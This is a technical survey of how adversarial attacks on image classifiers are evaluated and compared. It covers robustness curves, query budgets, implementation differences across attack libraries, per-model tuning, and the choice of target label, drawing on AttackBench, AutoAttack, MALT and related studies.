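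Scionis and colleagues collected 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, and attacked 1,000 images for each model and norm. Their pool of attacks contains seven minimum-norm attacks, including FMN, ALMA, DDN and σ-zero, though not every attack supports every norm. They also turned APGD into a minimum-norm attack by shrinking its perturbation budget for an image after each success and expanding it after each failure. The pool includes repeated runs from random starting points and runs aimed at particular wrong labels.

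They built the ensembles on 17 of the models. The procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack raises the average optimality index most per added query, until the total reaches 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. They then tested the ensembles on the 13 remaining models. The average index was within 0.4 percentage points of the average on the first 17, so the choice of attacks carried over to new models.

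AutoAttack reports accuracy at only one ε, so Scionis and colleagues reconstructed a curve by running it at ten budgets for each model and joining the points with straight lines. Nine budgets were percentiles of the distances on the attack frontier. The tenth was the usual reference budget, which is 12 in L1, 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L∞ on CIFAR-10, and 40, 3.0 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

The table compares AutoAttack with the largest ensemble on the 13 held-out models. The last column shows how many percentage points lower the models' accuracy was, on average, under the ensemble than under AutoAttack at the reference budget, so a positive number favours the ensemble.

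| Norm | Mean index, AutoAttack | Mean index, ensemble | Ensemble at least as good: index | Ensemble at least as good: reference budget | Mean advantage at the reference budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 97.83% | 98.94% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 |
| L2 | 97.14% | 99.56% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 |
| L∞ | 99.23% | 99.57% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | −0.2 |

In L2, the ensemble is clearly the stronger attack by both measures. The largest gap was on an ImageNet model that kept 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. In L∞, the norm researchers have tuned their attacks for most, the ensemble is stronger by the index, but AutoAttack is slightly stronger by accuracy at the reference budget.

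Two features of the index probably explain part of this disagreement. First, AutoAttack's curve is reconstructed with straight lines between ten budgets. Wherever the true curve falls below a line, the reconstruction makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is. Second, the frontier comes from the same pool as the ensembles, so if FAB or Square found a smaller perturbation than anything in the pool, the frontier would not include it. The comparison at the reference budget avoids both problems because it uses only measured accuracies. In that comparison, the ensemble was at least as strong in 28 of the 39 combinations of held-out model and norm.

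The L0 ensemble reached an index between 98.1% and 99.8% on the held-out models. AutoAttack has no L0 version to compare it with, so this result shows only that a few well-chosen attacks do nearly as well as the whole pool.

A curve can also save work when an evaluator compares defences. More queries can only lower a model's curve, so if a new model's curve after 4,000 queries lies below an established model's curve after 12,000, further attacks on the new model can't reverse the order. Scionis and colleagues give an L∞ example in which they could reject a model after a third of the full budget. But the new model isn't necessarily less robust, because a better attack might still lower the established model's curve.

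### How rankings of defences change with the budget

Dong and colleagues made an early case for curves in their benchmark of 15 attacks and 16 defended models. One of their examples compares two forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, ordinary PGD training and TRADES. In L∞, TRADES is more accurate at ε = 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. However, 0.15 is about 38 grey levels, and *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* puts the limit for recognising a CIFAR-10 image at 30. If the curves cross above that limit, the reversal may not matter in practice.

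Their table of conventional scores contains a more relevant crossing. Convex is a defence trained to give provable guarantees, and RSE adds random noise inside the network and averages the predictions. These are their results on CIFAR-10, with BIM as the attack for the last two columns:

| Defence | Ordinary accuracy | Median L∞ size | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | 66.3% | 0.016 | 34.3% |
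| RSE | 86.1% | 0.018 | 23.5% |

RSE has the larger median, but Convex has the higher accuracy at 8/255 (0.031), so the curves must cross between 0.016 and 0.031, well within the range of budgets researchers use for CIFAR-10. A paper that reported only one of these measures would not show that the ranking depends on the budget.

Risse and colleagues found even larger changes among small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table converts their error rates under L∞ attacks into the share of images still classified correctly:

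| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss (KW) | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Wide margins plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wide margins in several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at a budget of 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. Testing a few more budgets doesn't fully solve the problem. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two disjoint sets of budgets, there exist data and two classifiers such that the first is better on one set and the second on the other.

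In the study by Scionis and colleagues, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking as ε varied, and all 10 ImageNet models moved by at least two places in L∞. The rankings are probably more stable in practice than these numbers suggest. At very small budgets the ranking mostly reflects ordinary accuracy, and at very large ones all the models have near-zero robust accuracy, so a few images can change the order. Scionis and colleagues report only one pair of models whose L∞ curves crossed above the reference budget, so most of the movement in L∞ must have happened below it.

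They propose a second index to rank defences without choosing ε. It divides the area under a model's curve by the area under a "defense frontier", which uses the largest distance that any model achieved on each image. The frontier's area is the same for all models on a given dataset and norm, and the integration runs far enough to include every model's full curve. By the area identity, the index therefore ranks models exactly by mean perturbation size, with misclassified images counted as zeros.

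The index therefore hides crossings, like any other average. Among the CIFAR-10 models, C9, trained against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together, scores 60.4% in L2, and C19, trained against L∞ attacks, scores 59.5%. At the reference budget of 0.5, C9 keeps 58.9% accuracy under AutoAttack and C19 keeps 71.1%. C9 makes up the difference at larger budgets. Scionis and colleagues advise choosing between two defences by looking at the part of the curve that matters for the intended use.

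The rankings also depend on the norm. The model that ranked first in L∞ was in the bottom half in all the other norms. A model trained against L1 attacks was among the top three in L0, L1 and L2 but 16th of 20 in L∞. An evaluator who uses a full curve doesn't have to choose ε but still has to choose a norm.

### What agreement between averages can establish

Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, compared a Carlini-Wagner attack with PGD on 100 image classifiers (50 convolutional networks and 50 vision transformers). They had used PGD for their main study because it is faster, and wanted to know whether the slower attack would give similar results. For PGD, they searched for the smallest L2 budget that changed each image's label, as one would for a robustness curve. They then averaged the perturbation sizes for each network. On 100 images, the Spearman correlation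 between the two attacks' averages was 0.71.

A Spearman correlation compares only how the two attacks rank the networks. If the Carlini-Wagner perturbations had been exactly half the size of the PGD ones on every network, the correlation would have been 1. So the result doesn't show that the two attacks find perturbations of similar size or succeed equally often at any given ε.

Even as a measure of order, a correlation of 0.71 leaves considerable disagreement. If the averages are roughly normally distributed, the two attacks would rank about one in four pairs of networks in opposite orders. Part of the agreement may come from the mixture of network types. In the main study, vision transformers needed larger perturbations than convolutional networks on average, so two attacks that both detected this difference would correlate even if they disagreed within each type. But the main study ran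 PGD for only three iterations per budget, and if the comparison used the same setting, a stronger PGD might have agreed better with Carlini-Wagner.

The correlation supports using the faster attack to study broad trends across many networks, which is what Linsley and colleagues needed. They had a perturbation size for every image under both attacks, so they could also have plotted two curves for each network.

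### When a single budget is enough

Despite these problems, a single budget is often the right choice. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence needs a stated threat model, including what the attacker may change and by how much, because otherwise no experiment could refute claims about its robustness. If the claim is that a defence withstands L2 perturbations up to 1.5, an adversarial example of size 1.4 refutes it but one of size 1.6 doesn't, so the rest of the curve doesn't affect whether the claim is true.

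Fixed-budget attacks also need fewer queries when they are tested at a single budget. AutoAttack needed between 192 and 6,691 queries per image to test the held-out models at the L∞ reference budget, and running it at ten budgets would take several times as many. A single budget also suits leaderboards, because a new entry needs only one number, which everyone measures the same way.

Risse and colleagues know of no stated reasons for the standard budget values, although these values are widely used. They looked at 22 robustness papers from three major machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 gave results for only one budget.

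Developers can also tune a model to a fixed budget. On MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images, Risse and colleagues found that the curves of models trained for an L∞ budget of 0.1 changed slope at about 0.1. Training may have moved the decision boundaries just past that budget and gained little beyond it. This change in slope is visible on a curve but not in a single score at 0.1.

An evaluator comparing PGD with a Carlini-Wagner attack can plot a full curve for one and a few points for the other. The Carlini-Wagner attack produces its curve in one run. The evaluator can run PGD at the budget in the defence's claim and at two or three others, then plot the accuracies as points on the same axes. A point below the curve means that PGD is the stronger attack at that budget.

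## How do computing cost, tuning and code affect the comparison?

A minimum-norm attack keeps the smallest successful perturbation it has found, so its result can only improve as it runs longer. Two attacks may reach the same mean perturbation size with very different amounts of computation, and an attack that finds larger perturbations may do so only because it ran for less time.

### What a small perturbation costs

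Researchers measure an attack's computation in queries. A query is one forward or backward pass through the model, and an ordinary gradient step takes one of each. When Carlini and Wagner compared loss functions, they allowed 20 search steps of 10,000 iterations each, which is up to 200,000 iterations, or 400,000 queries, for one image and one target label. Newer attacks usually run for 100 to 1,000 iterations. Rony and colleagues report that DDN attacked 1,000 ImageNet images in under 10 minutes, while the Carlini-Wagner attack took more than 35 hours.

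Measured queries are more informative than the iterations listed in a paper's settings, which may be only an upper limit. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* allowed the Carlini-Wagner attack 40 search steps of 10,000 iterations each, or 400,000 iterations per image. The attack took 944 seconds on 1,000 MNIST images, while PGD took 3,825 seconds for 75,000 iterations per image. At PGD's speed, 400,000 iterations would have taken more than five hours, so the Carlini-Wagner runs probably stopped early.

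The number of queries can determine which attack looks stronger. Scionis and colleagues compared their ensembles of minimum-norm attacks with AutoAttack at the usual L1 budgets. The ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack on 2 of the 13 held-out models with 4,000 queries per image, on 7 with 8,000, and on 10 with 12,000. AutoAttack used at most 3,682 queries per image on these models, less than a third of what the largest ensemble used.

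In L2, extra computing doesn't explain the ensemble's advantage. On seven of the held-out CIFAR-10 models, the ensemble reduced accuracy more with 4,000 queries than AutoAttack did with between 5,872 and 7,006.

Counting queries is fairer than counting iterations, because FAB needs three passes per iteration and PGD needs two. But attacks that make the same number of queries can still take different amounts of time. On one CIFAR-10 model in the AttackBench study, the original code for APGD took 709 seconds for about 1,850 queries per image, while another library's version took 277 seconds for 1,990.

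### How newer attacks avoid the search over c

DDN (decoupled direction and norm) keeps the perturbation on a sphere around the original image. Each iteration takes a step along the normalised gradient and projects the result back onto the sphere. The radius shrinks by a fixed percentage if the image is adversarial and grows by the same percentage if it isn't, so DDN doesn't need a weight to balance two loss terms.

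FAB (fast adaptive boundary) treats the decision boundary near the current point as flat and projects both the current point and the original image onto it. The next point is a weighted average of the two projections, which keeps the search close to the original. After each success, FAB moves a tenth of the way back towards the original image and continues.

FMN (fast minimum norm) also changes the radius as it runs, and it works in all four norms. After a success, it shrinks the radius towards the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far. Otherwise, it expands it. Scionis and colleagues borrowed this rule for their minimum-norm version of APGD.

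### AttackBench's common cap

AttackBench (Cinà et al., AAAI 2025) limits each attack to 2,000 queries per image. It tests 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and from the attacks' original authors, against five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. The project page and the paper both give a total of 815 comparisons, but the runs listed in the paper add up to 650.

AttackBench wraps each model to count the passes. Once an attack has used its 2,000 queries on an image, the wrapper returns the correct label and a zero gradient, so the attack keeps running but makes no progress. The wrapper also records the smallest successful perturbation from the run, because some implementations return only the last one. Someone who uses those implementations directly may get worse results than AttackBench reports.

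All attacks were untargeted, and most used their default settings. The main exception was the Carlini-Wagner attack, whose defaults usually exceed the cap of 2,000 queries. Cinà and colleagues shortened it so that the entire search over c, including all iterations, fit within the cap, which is 1/200 of the attack's original maximum.

Fixed-budget attacks had to split the 2,000 queries among ten runs at different values of ε, which leaves PGD about 100 steps per run. An evaluator interested in only one ε could use all 2,000 queries, or about 1,000 steps, at that value, so the cap somewhat disadvantages fixed-budget attacks.

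The table gives the two highest average optimality indices in each norm, where 100% would match the best perturbation any attack found on every image:

| Norm | CIFAR-10, first | CIFAR-10, second | ImageNet, first | ImageNet, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% | σ-zero, 99.8% | FMN, 87.5% |
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 90.9% | APGD, 98.0% | PDPGD, 97.3% |
| L2 | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% | DDN, 98.6% | APGDt, 98.1% |
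| L∞ | APGDt, 97.6% | APGD, 97.5% | APGDt, 99.2% | PDPGD and FMN, 98.2% |

PDPGD adjusts the weight between its two goals during a single run, and APGDt runs APGD against several wrong labels in turn. APGD's high scores show that a good fixed-budget attack can compete with minimum-norm attacks even when it has to search for ε.

Some of these rankings are fragile. In L2 on CIFAR-10, DDN and APGD tie to one decimal place, but DDN did better on a model with a certified defence (88.7% against 81.1%) and APGD did better on a model that hides its gradients (92.8% against 83.2%). Testing images one at a time instead of in batches of 128 also put APGD ahead of APGDt in L∞.

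The Carlini-Wagner attack did not reach the top five in any norm. In L∞, it was among the five worst attacks on CIFAR-10, with an index of 62.5%. On one model, AdvLib's L∞ version of the attack succeeded on every image but had an index of only 0.6%, because its perturbations were far too large.

Its L2 results depended on both the model and the library. The last column below averages the results for all five CIFAR-10 models:

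| L2 attack and library | Undefended | Adversarially trained | Certified | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, AdvLib | 96.0% | 94.4% | 58.2% | 82% |
| Carlini-Wagner, Foolbox | 95.8% | 94.4% | 58.3% | 79% |
| Carlini-Wagner, CleverHans | 95.5% | 95.5% | 44.0% | 78% |
| Carlini-Wagner, ART | 84.8% | 68.8% | 46.6% | 69% |
| Carlini-Wagner, TorchAttacks | 65.3% | 84.4% | 60.3% | 65% |
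| DDN, Foolbox | 98.0% | 96.6% | 88.7% | 93% |

The best implementations of the Carlini-Wagner attack came within three percentage points of DDN on the undefended and adversarially trained models, even with a small fraction of the attack's original computing budget. Most of the gap in the average comes from the other three models.

One model can also change which attack has the higher average over five models. AdvLib's FAB had a higher L2 index than AdvLib's Carlini-Wagner attack on four of the five models, but on the model that hides its gradients, FAB scored 1.2% and Carlini-Wagner 79.0%. This lowered FAB's average to 75%, below Carlini-Wagner's 82%.

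### One attack, several implementations

Implementations of the same attack can run different numbers of iterations within the same query limit. According to Cinà and colleagues, some versions of FAB and the Carlini-Wagner attack compute the gradients of two logits separately, which takes two backward passes instead of one. On CIFAR-10, AdvLib's FAB used about nine backward passes for every two forward passes, presumably one for each wrong label. The query limit therefore allowed about 180 iterations, whereas the three passes per iteration given in FAB's paper would allow more than 600.

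Cinà and colleagues highlight the largest gap for APGD in L1 on CIFAR-10, where the original code has an index of 90.9% and ART's version has 26%. By default, ART restarts the attack five times and the original once. The extra restarts use up queries at one ε before the attack can try smaller values. Without a query cap, they would probably make the attack stronger. The two entries may also be different algorithms, because the results table labels the better one APGD-L1, a version designed for that norm. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a 2025 summary of AttackBench's lessons, cites the gap as a warning to check an implementation before using it.

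On ImageNet, AdvLib's APGD scored 95.9% in L2 and 97.0% in L∞, while the original code scored 36.2% and 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues note that the two versions use different losses by default. This difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the original code was among the best on CIFAR-10.

They announce five programming errors and describe three:

- The original code for BB, an attack that starts from a misclassified image and follows the decision boundary towards the original, crashes if any image in the batch lacks a misclassified starting point.
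- DeepFool in TorchAttacks fails on a batch if one label equals the number of classes.
- FMN in Foolbox crashes during projection in L0.

In the tables, TorchAttacks' APGD made one forward pass and no backward pass in L2. Its success rate on the undefended CIFAR-10 model was 5.2%, the same as the share of images that the model misclassifies without an attack. Its index should be zero by definition, but the table lists 66.2%. The indices of other implementations that often fail may also be too high, including those of ART's and TorchAttacks' Carlini-Wagner attacks on some models. This does not affect the first places, since every winner succeeded on at least 99.8% of the images.

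In AttackBench, Foolbox's version of BB was among the five worst attacks on CIFAR-10 in L1, L2 and L∞. On the undefended model in L2, it succeeded on 5.4% of the images, barely more than an attack that does nothing. But *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, which introduced BB in 2019, found it better than almost every rival it tested. Its poor result in AttackBench is therefore more likely due to a failure to find starting points than to a weakness of the algorithm.

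The follow-up by Scionis and colleagues in July 2026 leaves Carlini-Wagner and FAB out of its pool of attacks. It also shows that the best single attack may not belong in the best ensemble. DDN ranked first for L2 in AttackBench, but the procedure for building ensembles gave it no queries. It chose ALMA, PDGD (a relative of PDPGD) and the minimum-norm version of APGD, which together worked well on more images.

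### Would more computing have helped?

AttackBench shows what the Carlini-Wagner attack can do with 2,000 queries. The FAB paper gave it far more, with 40 search steps and up to 10,000 iterations in each. These are the mean L2 sizes of the successful perturbations:

| Dataset and training | Carlini-Wagner | FAB |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| MNIST, adversarial in L∞ | 1.76 | 1.12 |
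| MNIST, adversarial in L2 | 2.35 | 2.24 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial in L∞ | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial in L2 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

FAB and Carlini-Wagner nearly tie on the ordinary models and on all the CIFAR-10 models. FAB's main advantage there is speed. With ten restarts, it took 1,209 seconds for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 3,691 seconds for Carlini-Wagner.

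The MNIST model trained against L∞ attacks is different, and the means understate the gap between the attacks because they leave out failures. At an L2 budget of 3, the model classified 46.8% of the images correctly under the Carlini-Wagner attack and none under FAB with ten restarts. The median perturbation size over all images was between 2.5 and 3 for Carlini-Wagner and between 1 and 1.5 for FAB with 100 restarts. The Carlini-Wagner mean of 1.76 is possible only if the attack found no adversarial example for most of that 46.8%, since successes above 3 would have raised the mean.

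More iterations would probably not have solved this problem. The FAB paper attributes such failures to gradient masking, where a model's gradients give an attack little useful information even though adversarial examples exist nearby. PGD had similar trouble, but restarts helped. At the same budget of 3, accuracy fell from 59.8% with one start to 29.6% with ten and 13.4% with a hundred.

### Is it fair to tune an attack for each model?

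Tuning an attack's settings can sometimes help when running it longer doesn't. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* tried between one and 96 settings per attack, with 96 for the Carlini-Wagner attack, and repeated each setting five times. In its plots of strength against queries, it used the best setting for each model and each number of queries. For the L∞ success rates, it chose an ε at which the best attack left about half the images correctly classified.

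On an MNIST model trained against L∞ attacks, the Carlini-Wagner attack still did badly, with a median L2 perturbation size of 3.24, compared with 1.59 for DDN and 1.15 for BB. It beat DDN on two ImageNet models, with medians of 0.10 against DDN's 0.15 on one and 0.14 against 0.24 on the other. Rony and colleagues and AttackBench both found that DDN did better on ImageNet. The different results may be partly due to tuning, but those two studies also tested mostly different networks.

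The Carlini-Wagner attack is unusually sensitive to its settings. Using one setting for all models instead of the best one for each made it 16% worse but made BB no worse. A learning rate ten times too large or too small made Carlini-Wagner almost 50% worse. An evaluator who tunes a new attack but runs Carlini-Wagner with its defaults can therefore make the new attack look much better than it is.

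When the aim is to test a defence, tuning each attack for each model is fair, because an adversarial example within the budget disproves a claim of robustness no matter how many settings the evaluator tried. The FAB paper gives an example where tuning the step size alone was not enough. A CIFAR-10 model kept 90.2% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 with either of two step sizes. Dividing the logits by a million, which changes no predictions, reduced accuracy under PGD to 12.9% with the smaller step and 2.5% with the larger one. FAB, which is unaffected by the scale of the logits, reduced accuracy to 0.3% without tuning.

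Tuning an attack for each model can make it look better in a ranking than it should. Papers usually report the computation for only the winning run, not the tuning. With 1,000 steps per run, testing 96 settings five times each takes 480,000 steps per image, more than twice the maximum in Carlini and Wagner's original experiment.

An attack with more settings also has more chances to succeed by luck. Suppose each run has an independent 10% chance of solving a hard image, and the evaluator keeps the best result for each image. Five runs then solve it 41% of the time and 50 runs solve it 99.5% of the time, although the attack is the same. The effect is much smaller if the evaluator chooses one setting for the whole test set, because luck on individual images mostly averages out. In the 2019 comparison, any such advantage went to the Carlini-Wagner attack, which makes its poor result on the MNIST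 model more convincing.

Default settings avoid this advantage and show what an ordinary user would get, but they also favour attacks whose defaults happen to suit the test. ART's default of five restarts is reasonable, but it did badly under AttackBench's cap. The FAB paper took a middle course for PGD, trying six step sizes and keeping the one that worked best on average over several models. It then reported results on some of the same models, which it acknowledges favours PGD.

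Tuning on some models and testing on others also removes that advantage. Scionis and colleagues did this with their ensembles, which performed almost as well on the held-out models. This is evidence that the ensembles work well on new models of a similar kind. It is weaker evidence about defences that hide their gradients, which Scionis and colleagues acknowledge their attacks don't evaluate faithfully.

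## Which wrong label is the easiest to reach?

A targeted attack needs a target label, and the choice affects both the size of the perturbation and the amount of computation. Trying every wrong label takes 9 runs per image with 10 labels but 999 with 1,000, so evaluators usually use a fixed rule to pick one or a few. The most probable wrong label is a good guess, but another label sometimes needs a smaller perturbation.

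### Six target rules

Let y be the correct label of input x, and let the classifier have K labels. Evaluators commonly use six rules:

| Rule | Label the attack aims at | Runs per input |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | no particular label; any wrong one counts | 1 |
| Second most probable | the wrong label with the highest logit on x | 1 |
| Random | one of the K − 1 wrong labels, each with equal probability | 1 |
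| Least likely | the label with the lowest logit on x | 1 |
| Easiest | every wrong label in turn, keeping the smallest of the K − 1 perturbations | K − 1 |
| Hardest | every wrong label in turn, keeping the largest of them | K − 1 |

Carlini and Wagner call the random rule the average case, the easiest rule the best case and the hardest rule the worst case. They leave out untargeted attacks, which they regard as a quicker but often less accurate way to find the easiest label. With a perfect attack, the untargeted and easiest rules give the same perturbation size.

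Running 999 attacks on each ImageNet image would have taken too much computation, so Carlini and Wagner sampled 100 labels and kept the easiest and hardest of those. On average, the nearest label in such a sample is about the tenth nearest of all 999. Their ImageNet perturbation sizes are therefore somewhat too large for the easiest label and too small for the hardest.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced the least-likely rule in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016). An untargeted attack on ImageNet often changes the label from one breed of sled dog to another. They considered this mistake uninteresting and wanted errors such as a dog classified as an aeroplane. Their rule therefore targets the label that the network finds least probable, which for a well-trained network is usually very different from the correct one. They considered untargeted attacks sufficient for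 MNIST and CIFAR-10, because these datasets have few labels, all of them distinct.

Kurakin and colleagues scored their attacks by the classifier's accuracy, so an attack meant to get an image of a dog labelled "aeroplane" still counted as a success if the classifier labelled it "cat". But Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the chosen label.

### The distance to a label in a linear classifier

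In a linear classifier, each label i has a weight vector wᵢ and a constant bᵢ, and its logit is

Z(x)ᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ

Let mₜ = Z(x)ᵧ − Z(x)ₜ be the logit gap between the correct label y and a wrong label t. A perturbation δ changes this gap to mₜ − (wₜ − wᵧ)·δ. As in the earlier linear example, the cheapest way to close the gap is to move along its gradient, here wₜ − wᵧ, so the smallest perturbation that closes it has size

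dₜ = mₜ / ‖wₜ − wᵧ‖₂

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, use this ratio to find the nearest decision boundary. The logit gap measures how far the two logits have to move relative to each other, and the norm measures how fast they do so as the input changes. The second most probable label has the smallest gap, but another label can be nearer if its gap closes faster:

| Label | Logit gap | Norm of the weight difference | Distance |
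|---|---|---|---|
| Second most probable | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Third most probable | 3 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Least likely | 12 | 4 | 3.0 |

An evaluator who targeted the second most probable label would measure a distance of 1.0, two thirds more than the minimal distance of 0.6. The least likely label isn't always the hardest to reach. A label with a gap of 8 and a norm of 2 would be more probable than the least likely one but farther away, at a distance of 4.0.

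For the nearest label, the ratio is exactly the minimal distance. For any other label t, it is only a lower bound on the perturbation a targeted attack needs, because t has to score higher than every other label, not just y. Suppose the weight differences for the third and the least likely label form an angle of 60 degrees. A perturbation of size 3.0 straight towards the least likely label makes its score equal to the correct label's, but the third label then scores 4.5 higher than both. The attack has to steer away from the third label to make the least likely one score highest, which takes a perturbation of about 3.17.

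The nearest label can also depend on the norm. For L∞ perturbations, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide the gap by the L1 norm of the weight difference instead of the L2 norm. For example, label A might have a gap of 2 and weights that differ from the correct label's by 2 in a single coordinate, while label B has a gap of 3 and weights that differ by 1 in each of four coordinates. Label A is then nearer in L2, at 1.0 against 1.5, but label B is nearer in L∞, at 0.75 against 1.0.

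### How an untargeted attack can miss the nearest label

An untargeted attack that uses the logit gap pushes the image towards whichever wrong label currently has the highest logit. Suppose the second and third labels in the example above lie in opposite directions along a line. An untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack that starts at the original image moves towards the second label, because its logit is higher than the third's, and stops at a distance of 1.0. It misses the third label, which is only 0.6 away in the other direction.

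With a budget of 0.8, untargeted PGD from the same starting point fails. If it starts at a random point within the budget, it moves in the right direction 41% of the time, and at least one of two random starts succeeds 65% of the time. Running two targeted attacks, one for each label, always succeeds.

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, use a similar example to motivate MultiTargeted, a version of PGD that aims at a different wrong label on each restart. They prove that, for a linear classifier, MultiTargeted always finds the best perturbation within the budget with at least K − 1 restarts. They also drew a million random linear classifiers with three labels and one input value. With two restarts, ordinary PGD succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs where an attack could succeed, and on 92.39% of those where only one wrong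 label was within reach.

The proof does not apply to deep networks, and Gowal and colleagues construct cases in which ordinary PGD does better than MultiTargeted. On a well-known adversarially trained MNIST model, their tuned version of ordinary PGD reduced accuracy to 88.21%, while MultiTargeted reduced it to 88.36%.

With many labels, even one run per label takes too much computation. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, therefore aims its targeted attacks at the nine wrong labels with the highest logits on the original image. Targeting also reduces the computation FAB needs, because the untargeted version computes a gradient for every label at every step. The nine targets cover every wrong label on CIFAR-10 but less than 1% of them on ImageNet, where AutoAttack can miss the nearest label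 if its logit is low.

### MALT ranks labels by the ratio

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, choose the nine labels by estimated distance instead. MALT takes the 100 wrong labels with the highest logits and computes the gradient of each one's logit at the original image. It estimates the distance to each label by dividing the gap between that label's logit and the correct label's by the norm of the difference between their gradients. It then runs APGD for 100 steps towards each of the nine labels with the smallest estimated distances, stopping at the first success. MALT calculates these estimates only once, while DeepFool recalculates them at every step.

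The method assumes that the gradients stay roughly the same between the original image and the decision boundary. Melamed and colleagues proved a version of this for two-layer networks whose training data lie in a low-dimensional subspace. In two large networks, they found that the gradient hardly changed in random directions but changed more in adversarial ones. They also noticed that the logits looked less linear on an image where AutoAttack had failed. The estimate may be less reliable on such images, which are also where a better choice of label matters most.

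They tested MALT on nine robust models from RobustBench, with L∞ budgets of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-100:

| | ImageNet, 5 models | CIFAR-100, 4 models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under AutoAttack | 56.52% to 59.90% | 36.88% to 42.67% |
| Accuracy under MALT | 56.48% to 59.84% | 36.81% to 42.66% |
| Additional images fooled, per model | 1 to 3 of 5,000 | 0 to 7 of 10,000 |
| Speed relative to AutoAttack | 4.9 to 5.2 times | 3.4 to 3.9 times |

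MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack succeeded on, and on all but one model it succeeded on a few more. In two of the ImageNet cases, it reached the labels with the 18th and 52nd highest logits, which AutoAttack's targeted runs would never have tried. The CIFAR-100 figures are the best of five MALT runs, which favours MALT. To guard against this, Melamed and colleagues counted only the additional images on which MALT's label was outside the nine with the highest logits.

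MALT is faster than AutoAttack almost entirely because it leaves out other attacks. For an image that resists every attack, MALT needs 1,900 passes through the model and AutoAttack needs 9,727, of which Square uses 5,000 and FAB uses 2,727. APGD aimed at the nine labels with the highest logits would need only 1,800, because it skips the 100 gradients that MALT uses to rank the labels.

On the strongest ImageNet model, a Swin-L network, APGD with the labels chosen by logits left an accuracy of 59.94%, compared with 59.84% for MALT. The attacks succeeded on 962 and 967 images respectively, so the nine most probable wrong labels already included one that worked in about 99.5% of the cases. Replacing APGD with FAB made a larger difference than changing the labels, leaving an accuracy of 60.64% with MALT's labels.

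The ratio still orders the labels better. On the same model, MALT's first choice accounted for a much larger share of successful attacks than the wrong label with the highest logit did. An evaluator who can make only one or two targeted runs per image would therefore gain more from MALT than one who makes nine. The ratio may also matter more for minimum-norm attacks, because a nearer label reduces the measured perturbation size even when both labels lie within the budget. Melamed and colleagues report only success rates at fixed budgets, so this effect remains untested.

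MALT might also improve if its score used the L1 norm of the gradient difference. The score appears to use the L2 norm, as in the paper's lemma on linear classifiers, but the perturbation in the tests is limited in L∞, and DeepFool's formula uses the L1 norm for that case.

### Choosing labels in more recent attacks

Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, studied target labels in black-box attacks, which use only the model's outputs. Their method starts with an untargeted attack and, after a few steps, fixes the target as the wrong label that is most probable at that point. They tested it with SimBA, which changes an image along one direction at a time, and with Square, which adds random square patches. The untargeted versions of both attacks were designed only to lower the correct label's probability, so they were not directed towards any particular wrong label.

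On ResNet-50, an ordinary ImageNet network, their method raised SimBA's success rate from 43% to 70% and Square's from 81% to 94%. Aiming at a random label lowered the rates to 14% for SimBA and 53% for Square. In a separate test, aiming at the second most probable label from the start did almost as well as their method. With SimBA it succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 80% for their method, and with Square both succeeded 96% of the time. When Square used the logit gap as its loss, fixing a label made no difference, because that loss already follows the leading wrong label.

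The choice of label also made no significant difference on two adversarially trained models. Most attacks on these models either succeeded within 100 steps or never succeeded, so a better label could help on only a few images. This agrees with MALT's small gains, although Tariolle and Yger tested only 50 images.

The ensembles of Scionis and colleagues still rank labels by confidence. The smallest ensembles used none of their 4,000 queries for runs aimed at the nine most probable wrong labels. With 12,000 queries, these targeted runs received 5,200 in L0 and 4,700 in L2, but only 100 in L∞ and none in L1. Random restarts and additional attacks were usually a better use of queries than aiming at another probable label. The pool contained no runs with labels chosen by MALT's ratio, so these results don't show whether such runs would have received more queries.

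### Why the number of labels matters

The easiest label is the nearest of the K − 1 wrong labels and the hardest is the farthest, so adding labels tends to widen the gap between their distances. Suppose the distances to the wrong labels are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. With 10 labels, the easiest is 1.55 away on average and the hardest is 2.45 away. With 1,000 labels, the averages are 1.03 and 2.97. A random wrong label is 2.0 away on average in both cases.

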